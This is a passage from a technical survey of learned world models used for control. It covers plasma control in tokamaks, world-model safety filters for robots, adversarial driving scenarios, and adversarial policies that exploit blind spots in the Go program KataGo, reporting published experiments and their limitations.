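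Wu and colleagues also used their full model to train a controller that sets the voltages of 17 magnetic coils a thousand times per second. Its target was the recorded path of an earlier shot, so the desired behaviour was not new. During training in the model, the current differed from the target by an average of 2.55 kA, or 0.85%.

In the first series of eight shots, only three lasted long enough for the learned controller to take over, and it ran for 100 milliseconds in each. The plasma often disrupted after control returned to the conventional system, which could not always suppress the resulting voltage changes. Wu and colleagues used the same controller in a later series, after engineers had improved the machine's fast vertical control. The learned controller ran in three of five shots, for up to 400 milliseconds, and none of the three disrupted. It tracked the plasma's shape well but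 left its position steadily off target. Its precision was about the same as the conventional controller's.

In one early shot, the team set the target *triangularity*, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, 0.2 lower than in training. Within about 50 milliseconds, the upper and lower triangularity had come close to their new targets of 0.128 and 0.396. This is evidence that the controller can generalise to a new target, but not necessarily that the model can predict a new kind of plasma, because the model's data may well have included plasmas of that shape.

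### Avoiding tearing modes at DIII-D

In 2024, researchers at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, used a learned model to predict the likelihood of a tearing mode and trained a policy to avoid one by adjusting beam power and plasma triangularity. Wu and colleagues describe this controller as reactive because it used the model mainly to compute a reward rather than to simulate long runs. Sonker, Capone and colleagues object in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) that such methods stabilise the plasma by reducing beam power, which lowers the energy output, and by adding torque, which is difficult in large tokamaks.

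They instead used microwaves, which can heat a narrow band of the plasma and drive a current there. Three numbers describe the heating profile: its centre, width and strength. The profile stays the same throughout a shot, so the search is only over these three numbers.

The method, DynaBO, combines a slow-changing model with a fast-changing correction.

1. A recurrent network trained on DIII-D shots from 2010 to 2019 simulates the plasma under a candidate heating profile. A separate classifier estimates when a tearing mode would appear.
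2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process corrects that estimate, using the difference between predicted and observed times in similar shots. It also gives an uncertainty, which is larger for profiles unlike any it has data on.
3. The program picks the profile with the highest value of (corrected time) + α × (uncertainty).
4. The team runs the shot and adds the result to the Gaussian process within minutes, without retraining the network.

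In the third step, uncertainty makes a profile more attractive, whereas a pessimistic method would penalize it. DynaBO can try profiles that might be very good because the next shot is a test. The parameter α sets how much risk to take.

Sonker and colleagues had two hours on the tokamak. They first reproduced an earlier high-performance shot that had developed a tearing mode, then ran eight shots with heating profiles chosen by DynaBO. Four of the eight avoided tearing modes. Their baseline was 61 earlier shots with similar settings, in which people had chosen the heating profiles. Of those, 47 (77%) had tearing modes.

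The rate of stable shots rose from 23% to 50%, which Sonker and colleagues report as a 117% improvement, though they state that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. If the shots were independent and otherwise comparable, a method with the historical 23% success rate would get at least four stable shots out of eight about 9% of the time. The earlier shots also came from different days and machine conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

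The DynaBO shots were stable for 3,339 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,424 in the earlier shots. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the earlier figure both as the time under stability and as the time until a tearing mode. In the four DynaBO shots that developed a tearing mode, it appeared after 2,320 milliseconds on average. If the earlier figure covers only shots with tearing modes, DynaBO prevented some tearing modes but did not delay the rest.

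The search had little room for novelty because the program considered only a grid of profiles between the smallest and largest values on record for each of the three numbers. It could combine familiar settings in new ways but could not leave their recorded ranges. Tests on 281 past shots suggest that the correction was essential, because a search using the uncorrected network did not reliably find good profiles, even after more trials than there were shots in the dataset.

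### Good forecasts and poor control at EXL-50U

A model can predict recorded runs accurately and still be bad for training a controller. For example, in *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a controller stayed within tolerance in the learned model, but the plasma began to drift when the controller took over a real tokamak shot.

To study this gap, they ran a controlled experiment in simulation. A physics-based simulator, calibrated to one shot of EXL-50U, a compact Chinese tokamak, stood in for the real machine. They collected four datasets using the same policy, with the same kind of random noise in its actions. The datasets differed in whether four physical parameters of the plasma varied between runs, and in whether the target current stayed fixed or moved to a random value between 200 and 700 kA.

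Shi and colleagues trained models on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs from each dataset. They then trained controllers in the four largest models and tested them in the simulator without further adjustment. Each controller had to take the current from 495 kA to 400, 500 or 600 kA over 400 steps (0.4 seconds) while holding the plasma's shape. They tested each target once with the calibrated physics and once with altered physics, for six conditions in total.

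| What varied in the training data | Forecast error | Conditions completed | Average run length | Shortest run | Completed after training with action noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Physics only | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Target current only | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% | 1 of 6 |

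The forecast error is an average over held-out runs of all four kinds. The broadest dataset produced by far the best forecasts, and it was the only one for which the error fell with every increase in data. Expanding the narrowest dataset from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the model's error on runs of the kind it was trained on from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised its average error on the other three kinds from 0.960 to 1.060.

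The model that forecast best did not produce the best controller. Three controllers completed five conditions each, but the one trained on the broadest data failed after 43.2% of its worst run, while the one trained with varied physics alone reached 94.2%. All four controllers completed 400 steps inside the learned models, so performance there would not have revealed this difference. The held-out runs came from the policy that collected the data, so forecast error on them is weak evidence of a model's accuracy in the states that a new controller will reach. MuZero's models had a similar weakness when used to evaluate policies from later in training.

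These rankings are weak evidence. Each worst-case figure comes from a single run, and each entry had only one trained controller. The 94.2% and 43.2% figures each come from one failed run with a target of 400 kA. All five failures in the main test occurred with the calibrated physics, while every controller passed all three conditions with altered physics. Shi and colleagues don't explain this, but the altered plasmas they happened to draw may have been easier to control.

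Only the models trained on varied physics received the physical parameters as an input, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the data. The datasets had equal numbers of runs but not necessarily equal amounts of information, since one run from a broad dataset may contain more variety. No controller in the comparison ran on real hardware. The experiment is good evidence that lower forecast error doesn't always mean better control, but poor evidence about which kind of data is best for training a controller.

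The last column shows controllers trained with random disturbances to their own actions. This noise is commonly used to make policies more robust, but here it made them less robust. Controllers trained with the noise completed 5 of the 24 conditions, while those trained without it completed 19, including the same 5. In those five conditions, the average error in the current was 25.1 kA with the noise and 10.3 kA without it.

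Randomness had helped in the learned copy of Doom and in the TCV rampdowns. Shi and colleagues tried only one noise setting, which may have been too strong, as the highest temperature was in Doom. It may also have been the wrong kind of noise. The gap errors that improved the TCV schedules represented a specific problem that the TCV team had measured on the machine, whereas general noise in the actions may not resemble the differences between a learned model and the system it copies.

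### Checks before the hardware ran

The three teams that ran learned controllers or schedules on a tokamak made different checks beforehand and restricted the shots in different ways.

| Study | Checks in advance | Restrictions on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| TCV | Predictions on 131 held-out shots; schedules simulated under random conditions; target plasmas plotted against the training data | A fixed schedule designed around chosen instability limits |
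| HL-3 | Predictions on 70 held-out shots, most of them recent; the controller tested in the model | Voltage changes of at most 20 volts per millisecond; short control periods; gradual handover to and from the conventional controller |
| DIII-D | The method replayed on 281 past shots; a known unstable shot reproduced on the machine | Heating profiles within recorded ranges and constant during a shot |

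Held-out shots test a model on plasmas that earlier schedules or controllers produced, so this test has the weakness that Shi and colleagues demonstrate. Simulating the new schedule or controller in the learned model reaches the new states but can't reveal the model's own errors. Shi and colleagues recommend judging a model by its forecast error together with how often, how long and how accurately its controllers run in a separate reference simulator. The EXL-50U study had such a simulator. For rampdowns, existing simulators must make uncertain assumptions about effects such as the loss of H-mode, which is why the TCV team learned a model.

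After the vertical disruption at TCV, Wang and colleagues used a physics-based calculation of the vertical growth rate as an independent check on part of the problem. They fed small shape errors into it and found that the failed schedule was more sensitive to them than the later successful one. Running the calculation before the failed shot might have exposed the weakness, but only if someone had thought to vary the plasma's position. None of the three teams reports searching for the disturbances most likely to make its plan fail.

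## Robot safety filters trained against an adversary in a world model

Roboticists have a method for finding disturbances that would make a plan fail, such as the positioning error that made a schedule fail at TCV. The method treats safety as a game between a controller chosen to avoid failure and a disturbance chosen to cause it. A *safety filter* uses the solution to check the actions another program proposes, and replaces those that would make failure unavoidable. The other program can then try strategies that do not appear in any record, but the filter must determine which of them to allow.

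### Reachability as a game

The designer first defines a *margin* ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure and otherwise measures how far s is from one. The value V(s) is the lowest margin the system will ever have, starting from s, if both sides play as well as they can:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d))}.

Here a is the controller's action, d is the disturbance's reply, and f gives the next state. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the present margin and the worst future one, so nothing after a crash can offset it. If V(s) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure from s whatever the controller does.

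Suppose a warehouse cart is heading for a line it must not cross, and its margin is its distance from the line in metres. In each step it coasts or brakes, then moves a distance equal to its speed. Braking lowers the speed by 2 metres per step on a dry floor, but by only 1 if the disturbance makes the floor slippery.

The cart starts 5 metres from the line at a speed of 4. On a dry floor it brakes to a speed of 2, moves to 3 metres from the line, and then stops, so the value is 3. The table shows what happens if it brakes at every step on a slippery floor.

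| Distance from the line | Speed | Margin now | Lowest margin later | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The calculation runs from the bottom row to the top. The cart ends up a metre past the line, so the value is −1 even in the first row, where the cart is still 5 metres from the line.

A filter would let the cart coast from 11 metres at a speed of 4, because the cart would then have 7 metres left and could stop within 6, even on a slippery floor. The filter would replace a second coast with braking, because coasting again would leave only 3 metres.

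The exact method calculates V at every point of a grid of states. With 50 points per dimension, that is 125,000 points in three dimensions and nearly 10¹⁷ in ten, so the method can't handle camera images. Someone also has to write down the margin, which is easy when it is the distance to a line but very hard for something like spilling the contents of a bag.

### The latent safety filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) avoids both problems by solving the recursion inside a world model. This version does not yet include a disturbance, only a controller that chooses the best available actions in the model's predicted future. It has three learned parts.

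1. A world model predicts the next latent state.
2. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin.
3. Reinforcement learning in imagined runs produces an approximate value function and a *safety policy*, which picks the action with the highest value.

In a test with a simulated car, the imagined runs start from recorded observations and stop after 25 steps so they don't drift too far from the data.

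When the robot is working, the filter uses the world model to predict the state one step after each proposed action. If the predicted state has a value above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The same filter can therefore check actions proposed by a person at the controls or by any other program.

The simulated car moves at a constant speed and can only steer, so the exact solution is available for comparison. The image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could. A policy trained the same way, but with the car's true position and dynamics, succeeded from 246.

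In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 64% of 50 runs and knocked over a red block in the other 36%. With the filter, it succeeded in 80% and knocked one over in 20%. A competing method, which estimates the probability of failure, was very sensitive to its risk limit. At a 10% limit it succeeded in 68% of runs, and at 5% it left 70% unfinished.

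For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, 150 runs in which the robot grasped the bag without spilling, and 150 runs in which it spilled. They also deliberately trained a bad policy to copy people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

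### When the model imagines its way back to safety

The filter still worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the M&M bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had no data on how the stiffer bags move.

A more general failure occurs in states that the data lack altogether. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested the simulated car with a forbidden region that no recorded run had entered. When the world model generated a run in which the car drove into the region, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The filter learns from such generated runs, so it learns that driving into the region is harmless. This is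 model exploitation by the safety filter itself.

Seo and colleagues propose a filter called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the filter measures disagreement as

u = (entropy of the networks' averaged prediction) − (average entropy of their separate predictions).

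Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero. If each predicts a different narrow distribution, u is large.

The disagreement measure uses the state and the action together because a state the model wrongly predicts can still resemble those in the training data. In a test where the whole forbidden region was missing from the data, a filter that checked only the predicted state recognised 56% of unsafe states. The disagreement measure correctly recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones.

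Seo and colleagues set the threshold for u with *conformal prediction*, which takes thresholds from held-out data and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They score each held-out run by a high quantile of its disagreements, then take a high quantile of those scores as the threshold. With 99 held-out runs and an allowance of 5%, for example, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. At least 95% of new runs of the same kind should then stay below the threshold on all but a permitted share of their steps. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it doesn't establish what share of unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch.

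The filter then replaces the margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where z is the latent state, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Disagreement above ε makes the margin negative, exactly as a crash would. Because the recursion looks ahead, the filter also steers away from familiar states that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The table shows percentages over 1,000 starting positions. The last column is the average share of actions the filter replaced.

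| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| UNISafe, plain variance between networks | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the earlier filter but replaced about five times as many actions. The version in the last row, which does not distinguish randomness from unfamiliarity, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

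They also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower, with 720 recorded runs as training data. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the earlier filter. UNISafe has no guarantee for the system as a whole, and low disagreement doesn't mean a prediction is right.

### Putting the adversary back

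The latent safety filter judges an action by its expected outcome. But the same movement can slide a fried egg onto a plate or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera can't see. In Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, the disturbance returns as a network that alters the world model's predictions. Their method, LUCID, trains this adversary to choose the altered next state z′ that minimises

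V(z′) + λ₁[unfamiliarity of z′ − ε₁]₊ + λ₂[distance from the model's own prediction − ε₂]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term favours dangerous outcomes. The other two penalise an outcome if it is unlike the recorded states, or if the altered prediction departs too far from the original. The distance is the KL divergence, which Dreamer 4 uses to keep its policy near the cloned one. Conformal prediction on held-out runs sets both thresholds. A safety policy trains against the adversary at the same time.

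RAMBO also trained a model as an adversary, but that model could predict almost anything outside the data. LUCID uses a soft penalty, which discourages its adversary from leaving the data but doesn't forbid it. Experiments with the simulated car show how much this matters. In one version the disturbance could reverse the steering, and in the other it could push the car sideways or forwards. The table gives the percentage of states that each filter misjudged, compared with an exact solution.

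| Adversary | Steering: safe states rejected | Steering: unsafe states accepted | Pushes: safe states rejected | Pushes: unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| LUCID | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 38.1 | 0.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| Distance limit halved | 1.1 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| Distance limit doubled | 12.6 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.7 |

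Without the penalty, the adversary produces crashes in the world model that could not happen in reality, so the filter rejects three quarters of the safe states in the version with pushes. This is also model exploitation, but by the adversary, which tries to cause failures.

In a simulated task, an arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. Without a filter, one policy succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. The ordinary latent filter made almost no difference, but LUCID raised success to 73% and cut failures to 19%. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, no run succeeded.

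Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 different physical settings each. LUCID raised the number of runs that avoided failure in all 20 settings from 10 without a filter to 77. The share of replays that failed fell from 47% to 11%, but the share that succeeded barely changed, from 33% to 34%. In this test, then, the filter mostly turned failures into unfinished runs, which is useful if a failure breaks something.

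In a test on a real arm serving imitation fried eggs from a spatula, where different kinds of tape on the spatula varied the friction, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The adversary was also used without a safety policy, to compare eight candidate action sequences by their worst plausible outcomes. This raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, but with only 20 trials per method, the difference is 14 successes instead of 7. The adversary can only produce outcomes that the world model can represent, so it may still miss hazards that are absent from the data.

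### Learning from prediction errors as they happen

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery patch and suddenly travels 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts. Nothing in the current state and action looked unusual, and UNISafe's networks had all learned from data without the patch, so their predictions continued to agree and the car hit an obstacle.

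Their own filter measures the model's error directly at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. It then evaluates the proposed action by the lowest value anywhere in a ball around the next predicted state. Large recent errors make the ball bigger, which makes the filter more cautious.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which corrects itself as new errors arrive. At each step, the radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, and αₜ changes by

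λ × (target miss rate − 1) if the latest error exceeded the radius, and λ × (target miss rate) if it didn't.

Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the next ball, and any other step raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A fixed cap, set from held-out runs, keeps the ball from growing large enough to include states with no physical meaning.

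They also prove a bound on how often errors exceed the radius when the cap applies, but it is loose with their hardware settings. For a 100-step run, it guarantees with 75% probability that this happens in at most 62% of steps, assuming the run resembles the held-out ones. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. When the throw was unusually forceful, their filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed throws, while the other two rescued few. When the model received camera images ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many throws as theirs. Delayed images look normal, which may be why UNISafe responded too weakly.

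The opposite problem appeared in a simulated task, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase while the researchers disturbed the model's timing. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, called the safety policy repeatedly, and stalled. The error-based filter had the highest success rate under these disturbances. It let the robot enter unfamiliar states and handed back control once the predicted danger had passed.

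This approach can react only after it detects an error, so its correction comes too late if the first wrong prediction concerns an irreversible step.

### Counting the safe actions a filter refuses

A filter may refuse a safe action because its latent state leaves out something relevant, even if the data cover the situation well. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 40 of a dataset's 100 safe transitions share cells with unsafe ones, the overlap is 40%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 40 to refuse every unsafe transition.

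They compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block appears in a random place. The first design trains a classifier on the planner's latent state. The second adds safety labels to the training of the world model. The third uses a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold using held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter should accept a new unsafe action at most 2% of the time. The table gives percentages.

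| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted where the block is the cause | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 39 |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 72 |

The planner alone also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%.

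To find the cause, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, because its encoder had discarded information about the block. The filter with the separate encoder got 86% of the pairs right. All three filters met the 2% target or came very close, so a filter can satisfy an average guarantee while being almost unable to detect one kind of hazard.

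The overlap applies only to decisions made cell by cell. The trained filters read the full latent state, so they can refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap. The results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee applies to unsafe actions like the random ones in the recordings and doesn't automatically extend to actions a planner chooses.

### Competing with a filter switched on

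Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a filter guarding against every possible opponent made four-legged robots bolder and harder to beat in a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster counts as the cause of a collision.

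S2C trains the robot in two stages. The robot first learns a safety filter by playing against an adversary that only tries to make it fail. It then learns to win against its current opponent and a growing pool of earlier ones, while the filter corrects its actions. The filter stays on when the robot competes. Training takes place in simulation, without a dynamics model fitted to recordings, so this case is relevant to filters and opponents but not to gaps in a dataset.

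Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce either player's performance in a game where both sides play safely. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. If a player at an equilibrium of the filtered game could gain without the filter by switching to another safe strategy, the player could make the same gain with the filter, because the filter wouldn't alter that strategy. This contradicts the equilibrium.

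An action counts as safe here only if it leaves the robot able to avoid failure whatever the opponent does. The theorem doesn't cover moves that are safe only against sensible opponents, and a learned filter is not perfect.

In simulation, S2C had the highest win rate against eight other safe-learning methods, with 3,900 trials for each pairing in the symmetric game. It was also the least exploitable there, as measured by the net win rate of the strongest opponent tested. Like regret in Dyna-PSRO, this measure covers only the opponents tested, and another might do better. In hardware tests, the trained robot faced a person who used strategies it had not met in training. As attacker, it feinted past its opponent to score, so the filter evidently allowed tactics that nobody had programmed.

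### Searching for crashes on purpose

The same kind of search can also test a system for failures. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presented an early example, called STRIVE. It starts with a recorded traffic scene and a driving program to test. A model trained on real traffic represents the vehicles' movements as latent variables, and STRIVE adjusts these variables until another vehicle collides with the car the program is driving.

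Without further limits, the search would find drivers who swerve into the car for no reason. STRIVE therefore penalises movements that are unlikely under the traffic model, much as LUCID penalises unfamiliar outcomes. A second search looks for a path on which the tested car would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, the scenario is of little use for improving the driving program. Rempe and colleagues used the remaining scenarios to tune a rule-based planner.

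Newer simulators can generate a car's sensor readings as well as the movement of vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene or the weather. The evidence in the announcement was mostly example scenes, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. These show that the model can generate varied scenes, but a simulated crash is useful evidence only if the other road users react as real ones would, and realistic images don't show whether they do.

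### Unfamiliar actions that would have been safe

A filter can reject a good strategy because the training data lack it. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the simulated car's world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter then classed states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn, even though turning right would have worked. Missing data had led to the opposite mistake in the forbidden region, where the model predicted an escape that didn't exist. A filter that ignores its own uncertainty can therefore class safe states as unsafe or unsafe states as safe.

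UNISafe makes the errors more consistent by rejecting whatever its networks disagree about. It would probably reject a right turn that is missing from the data, along with real dangers. Its limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this, because the limit applies to runs like the recorded ones, so a filter could reject every new strategy and still meet it. Pessimism can again rule out new strategies, but here a separate filter imposes it on whatever strategy the robot's own program has found.

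Better design can reduce the number of safe actions a filter refuses. In the maze, the separate encoder halved that number without any new data, because it kept information that the other encoders had discarded. LUCID's limits on its adversary also prevented many needless refusals. Neither change helps when the records contain nothing about an action's consequences, because no threshold can then separate a safe new action from a dangerous one, just as no analysis of the three recorded payoffs could solve the two-by-two game.

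The remaining option is to try the action where a mistake is recoverable. Seo and colleagues suggest using disagreement to guide safe exploration, which resembles how DynaBO was used to choose the next shot at DIII-D. Cao and Bansal's error-based filter already allows some exploration, since it lets the robot continue until observations contradict the model. For larger steps, a team could loosen the filter gradually and write down its predictions before each trial, as at TCV.

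The robot experiments don't show how many good strategies the filters blocked. Replaying successful runs tests only whether a filter preserves behaviour that people have already demonstrated. To count the unfamiliar actions that a filter wrongly blocked, researchers would have to carry out the blocked actions, including the dangerous ones.

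## Searching for play that defeats the Go program KataGo

An unfamiliar action can break a robot, but in Go the worst it can do is lose a game. A computer can also simulate Go's rules exactly, so a search has no errors in a learned dynamics model to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead looked for errors in a learned opponent. This victim was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Unlike the tricks that worked only in the learned copy of Doom, play that exploits KataGo's errors wins real games, because KataGo is the real opponent.

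KataGo learned by playing itself, as MuZero did, but its search uses the actual rules of Go. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The paper's fourth version, from 2023, has the most complete results. The first version described only the weaker of two attacks, and the second reported tests of a less successful form of the stronger one.

### Training against a frozen opponent

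The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its training combined three techniques.

1. *Games against the victim.* The attacker began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
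2. *Search with the victim's network.* On the attacker's turns, the tree search chose moves in much the same way as MuZero's. On the victim's turns, it drew a move from KataGo's own network. An ordinary self-play search would have used the attacker's network for both sides, and so would have planned for the wrong replies.
3. *Stronger and stronger victims.* A random network almost always loses to a strong one and learns little from it. The attacker therefore started against an early version of KataGo and moved on whenever its win rate passed a threshold of 50%, later 75%. Once it reached the strongest network, KataGo was allowed more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations, or *visits*, per move. The attacker itself used 600.

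The rules of Go and KataGo's network together give the attacker a dynamics model, which predicts the position after KataGo's reply. The model is close to exact when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, it plays better than its network alone, so the model underestimates its strength. Wang and colleagues found games in which the attacker put off a winning capture because its search predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. They examined five positions in which the attacker had given up a win, and it found the right move in all five when it also simulated KataGo's search. But this can multiply the computation needed for each prediction by thousands.

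### Winning by a pass

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The game ends after two passes in a row, and each player scores their stones plus the empty areas that border only their stones.

In the *pass attack*, the attacker secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. Human players would usually agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games leave most of them in place unless KataGo captures them. If KataGo passes too soon, the attacker also passes and the game ends. The attacker scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for empty areas that also border the attacker's scattered stones.

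KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and was set to use them, so its losses are more than a technicality. In 250 games without search, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

The pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. But when KataGo used eight visits per move, the standard attack won 15% of games, and at 32 visits it stopped working. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a simple patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory. A new attacker they trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness.

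### Capturing a ring of stones

The *cyclic attack* takes up most of a game.

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo can easily surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring, often while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

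KataGo can usually escape by capturing the small group inside the ring, which is easy because that group has few liberties. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply only when the capture is imminent, often one move before.

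David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information could circulate, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and the ring would look safe. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but barely affected the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the mistake, but it doesn't establish that repeated counting is the reason.

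### How much search helps

The table shows how often the cyclic attack beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Search clearly helps, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance because there were only 50 games at each of the two largest search budgets.

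The attacker also learned to set traps that KataGo had to spot earlier. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when an earlier version of the attacker beat KataGo at 1,600 visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

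Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the attacker's share at 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training used more compute. The attack therefore takes much less compute than building a stronger Go program, but it still took about a million games.

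### Why a beginner can beat the attacker

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. There is therefore no single order of strength: beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

This happens because the attacker learned to play against one opponent. It gives away much of the board to set up its trap, so it loses to anyone who captures the inner group in time. Further training against a newer KataGo reduced its win rate against the original from 97% to 56%. Its search also models every opponent as KataGo, which may cause some of its losses to people.

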